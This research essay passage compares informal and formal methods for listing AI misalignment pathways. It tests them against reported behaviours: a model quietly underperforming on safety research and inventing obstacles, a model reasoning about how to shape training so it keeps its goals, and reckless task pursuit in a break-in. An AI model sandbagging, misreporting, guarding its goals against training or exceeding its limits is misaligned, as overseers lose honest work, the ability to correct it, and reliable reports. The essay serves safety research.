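The items on informal lists come from theories about what training rewards and from models' observed misbehaviour. An analyst using FMEA or STPA instead derives items from the structure of the system, meaning its parts, commands and feedback. An analyst can learn little from that structure about what goals a model might have, so the formal analyses, including ASI-PATH and Barrett and colleagues' table, took their ideas about goals from informal work.

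The formal methods contributed most of the content about organisations and timing. In its February report, Anthropic reasons that a few clearly detected sabotage attempts could lead it to withdraw or restrict the model. Mylius's scenario, in which commercial pressure delays a shutdown, shows how that could fail. Anthropic also reasons that most pathways would take at least a few days to become irreversible. An auditor could check that assumption for each pathway using Carlucci and colleagues' comparison of response time with time until harm. Shah and colleagues class incentives and culture as structural risks and leave those out of scope, which excludes much of what the formal methods are good at finding.

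There are exceptions in both approaches. Kenton and colleagues' shared threat model includes leaders who fail to respond to warnings, and Carlucci and colleagues listed an agent that bypasses restrictions.

Items in a formal analysis are easier to trace than items in an informal list. A reader of an STPA can follow a loss scenario back to an unsafe control action, a hazard and a loss, and can see which forms of a command the analyst considered. Kenton and colleagues let readers trace each threat model to a publication, but not to whatever made its author think of it. Anthropic explains that it concentrates on its own offices because its models are likely to get powerful access there first, but a reader cannot reconstruct why it lists eight pathways. This matters when the list changes, because somebody has to judge whether an item was dropped for a good reason.

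Agreement between analysts is poorly documented for both approaches. *Cheat sheet of AI X-risk* calls Kenton and colleagues' classification inadequate because it does not distinguish the technical causes finely enough. In a later comment on the 2022 post, one of its authors added a new threat model and was unsure which cause to put it under. Carlucci and colleagues acknowledge that control structures could also vary between analysts. Even if analysts agreed, this would not prove much if they had all read the same papers.

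It is hard to show that either approach has produced an item that nobody had thought of. Formal analyses of AI have found some unfamiliar items, such as the data filter that removes new English words and the safety officer who is allowed to expand a deployment but apparently not to restrict it. Informal reviewers have found others, such as the harmful idea that spreads from outside. None of these is a new kind of disposition, and the best-known surprise of that kind, emergent misalignment, came from an experiment.

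### Three behaviours from autumn 2026

One way to test a list is to check whether it had a place for something discovered later. The test below compares three behaviours that developers and researchers documented in autumn 2026 with three earlier lists. The placements are illustrative and do not come from any published study.

The first behaviour is covert underperformance. In *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that its model GPT-6 Astra did worse work on some safety research without saying so. Staff had seen it abandon working solutions and invent obstacles. On matched coding tasks, it completed about 10% of the graded items when the work was described as safety research and about 16% when described as research on making models more capable. The drop was associated with the model's ethical doubts about the work.

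The second comes from the safety lab Apollo Research, in *GLM-5.3 Sometimes Considers How Train-Time Actions Shape Future Behavior* (October 2026). During training, GLM-5.3 occasionally reasoned, unprompted, about how its actions would shape future models. It seemed to be protecting goals that it believed its developers wanted. Apollo warned that the same reasoning could preserve bad goals.

The third is the reckless task pursuit behind the Mythos 5 break-in, which Anthropic described in September 2026.

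An entry counts as specific if someone who had read it would have known roughly what to test for. It counts as general if it covers the behaviour but gives little idea of what to look for. "Other" means the behaviour fits only a catch-all entry or none. The informal list is Anthropic's from February 2026. For Barrett and colleagues, the test uses the six false beliefs about an AI that they describe.

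| Behaviour | ASI-PATH (2016) | Barrett and colleagues (2025) | Anthropic's pathways (February 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Covert underperformance on safety research | Other | General: the model hides its abilities | Specific: poor work on safety research |
| Reasoning about how training shapes later models | General: the AI is not open to training | General: deceptive alignment | General: poisoning later models' training data |
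| Reckless task pursuit in a misconnected test | General: containment fails | General: unnoticed change of conditions | Other |

Anthropic's first pathway is the only specific entry, and it is a good one. It describes a model that writes buggy code, explores unpromising ideas and offers false conclusions more often than its general ability would suggest. Anthropic rated monitoring a weak safeguard against this, and OpenAI's monitors did mostly miss it. METR had objected that Anthropic's case against this pathway relied too heavily on tests of the model's alignment.

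However, Anthropic's description suggests the wrong motive. Its example is a model that performs badly on work that could lead to its disempowerment, whereas GPT-6 Astra's drop in performance coincided with ethical doubts. A developer who tested only research that threatened the model's power might have missed tasks that the model found objectionable.

GLM-5.3's reasoning fits oddly into ASI-PATH because the tree treats stable goals and openness to training as separate safety measures. A model that protects the goals it thinks its developers want could count as a success for the first measure and a failure for the second. This conflict was visible in the tree ten years before the behaviour appeared, though the tree does not settle which measure matters more. Anthropic's nearest pathway fits less well, because it involves writing harmful data for a successor rather than influencing what training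 does to the model itself.

None of Anthropic's eight pathways covers the reckless break-in, even though it happened at Anthropic. This is not necessarily an error, since the pathways cover only steps towards a catastrophe and the break-in did far less damage. ASI-PATH has an entry for the containment failure but none for the model's disposition to exploit it. The closest entry in Barrett and colleagues' table includes nothing about a model explaining away evidence that conditions have changed.

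### Hindsight and broad headings

These results depend heavily on judgement, and it is tempting to stretch a heading to fit a behaviour that is already known. For example, someone who favoured ASI-PATH could put the covert underperformance under "an adversary interferes" by treating the model itself as the adversary. Barrett and Baum probably had people in mind, but their wording does not rule out a model.

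A broader list would also have scored better. Under Shah and colleagues' wide definition of "knowingly", all three behaviours could count as misalignment, leaving none under "other". A list with the single entry "misaligned behaviour" would score equally well but be useless. Counting how often a behaviour falls under "other" therefore favours vague lists unless the evaluator also considers the number of specific entries.

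The choice of behaviours probably favours the informal list. Researchers look for what they already worry about, so they are less likely to notice and write up a behaviour that nobody had listed. Poor work on safety research, for example, had been on Anthropic's list since 2025. Anthropic found its break-ins only when events at OpenAI prompted it to go back through old test runs. In a follow-up letter, the office of US Rep. Casar referred to 141,006 runs that Anthropic had reviewed and asked whether the three incidents it had found were the only ones; Anthropic's September assessment covered four.

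The comparison is also unfair to the formal methods, because ASI-PATH is ten years older than Anthropic's list. If the comparison had used Carlucci and colleagues' June 2026 STPA instead of ASI-PATH, a formal method would have had the best entry for the reckless break-in. When a list was written, and how much its authors had read by then, may matter more than the method they used.

In a fairer test, analysts would publish their lists before the behaviours are known, with written rules for what counts as a match. A year later, judges who did not know which method produced which list would try to match new incidents, mixed with invented ones, to the headings in each list. If they matched the invented incidents as often as the real ones, the headings would be too broad to predict anything.
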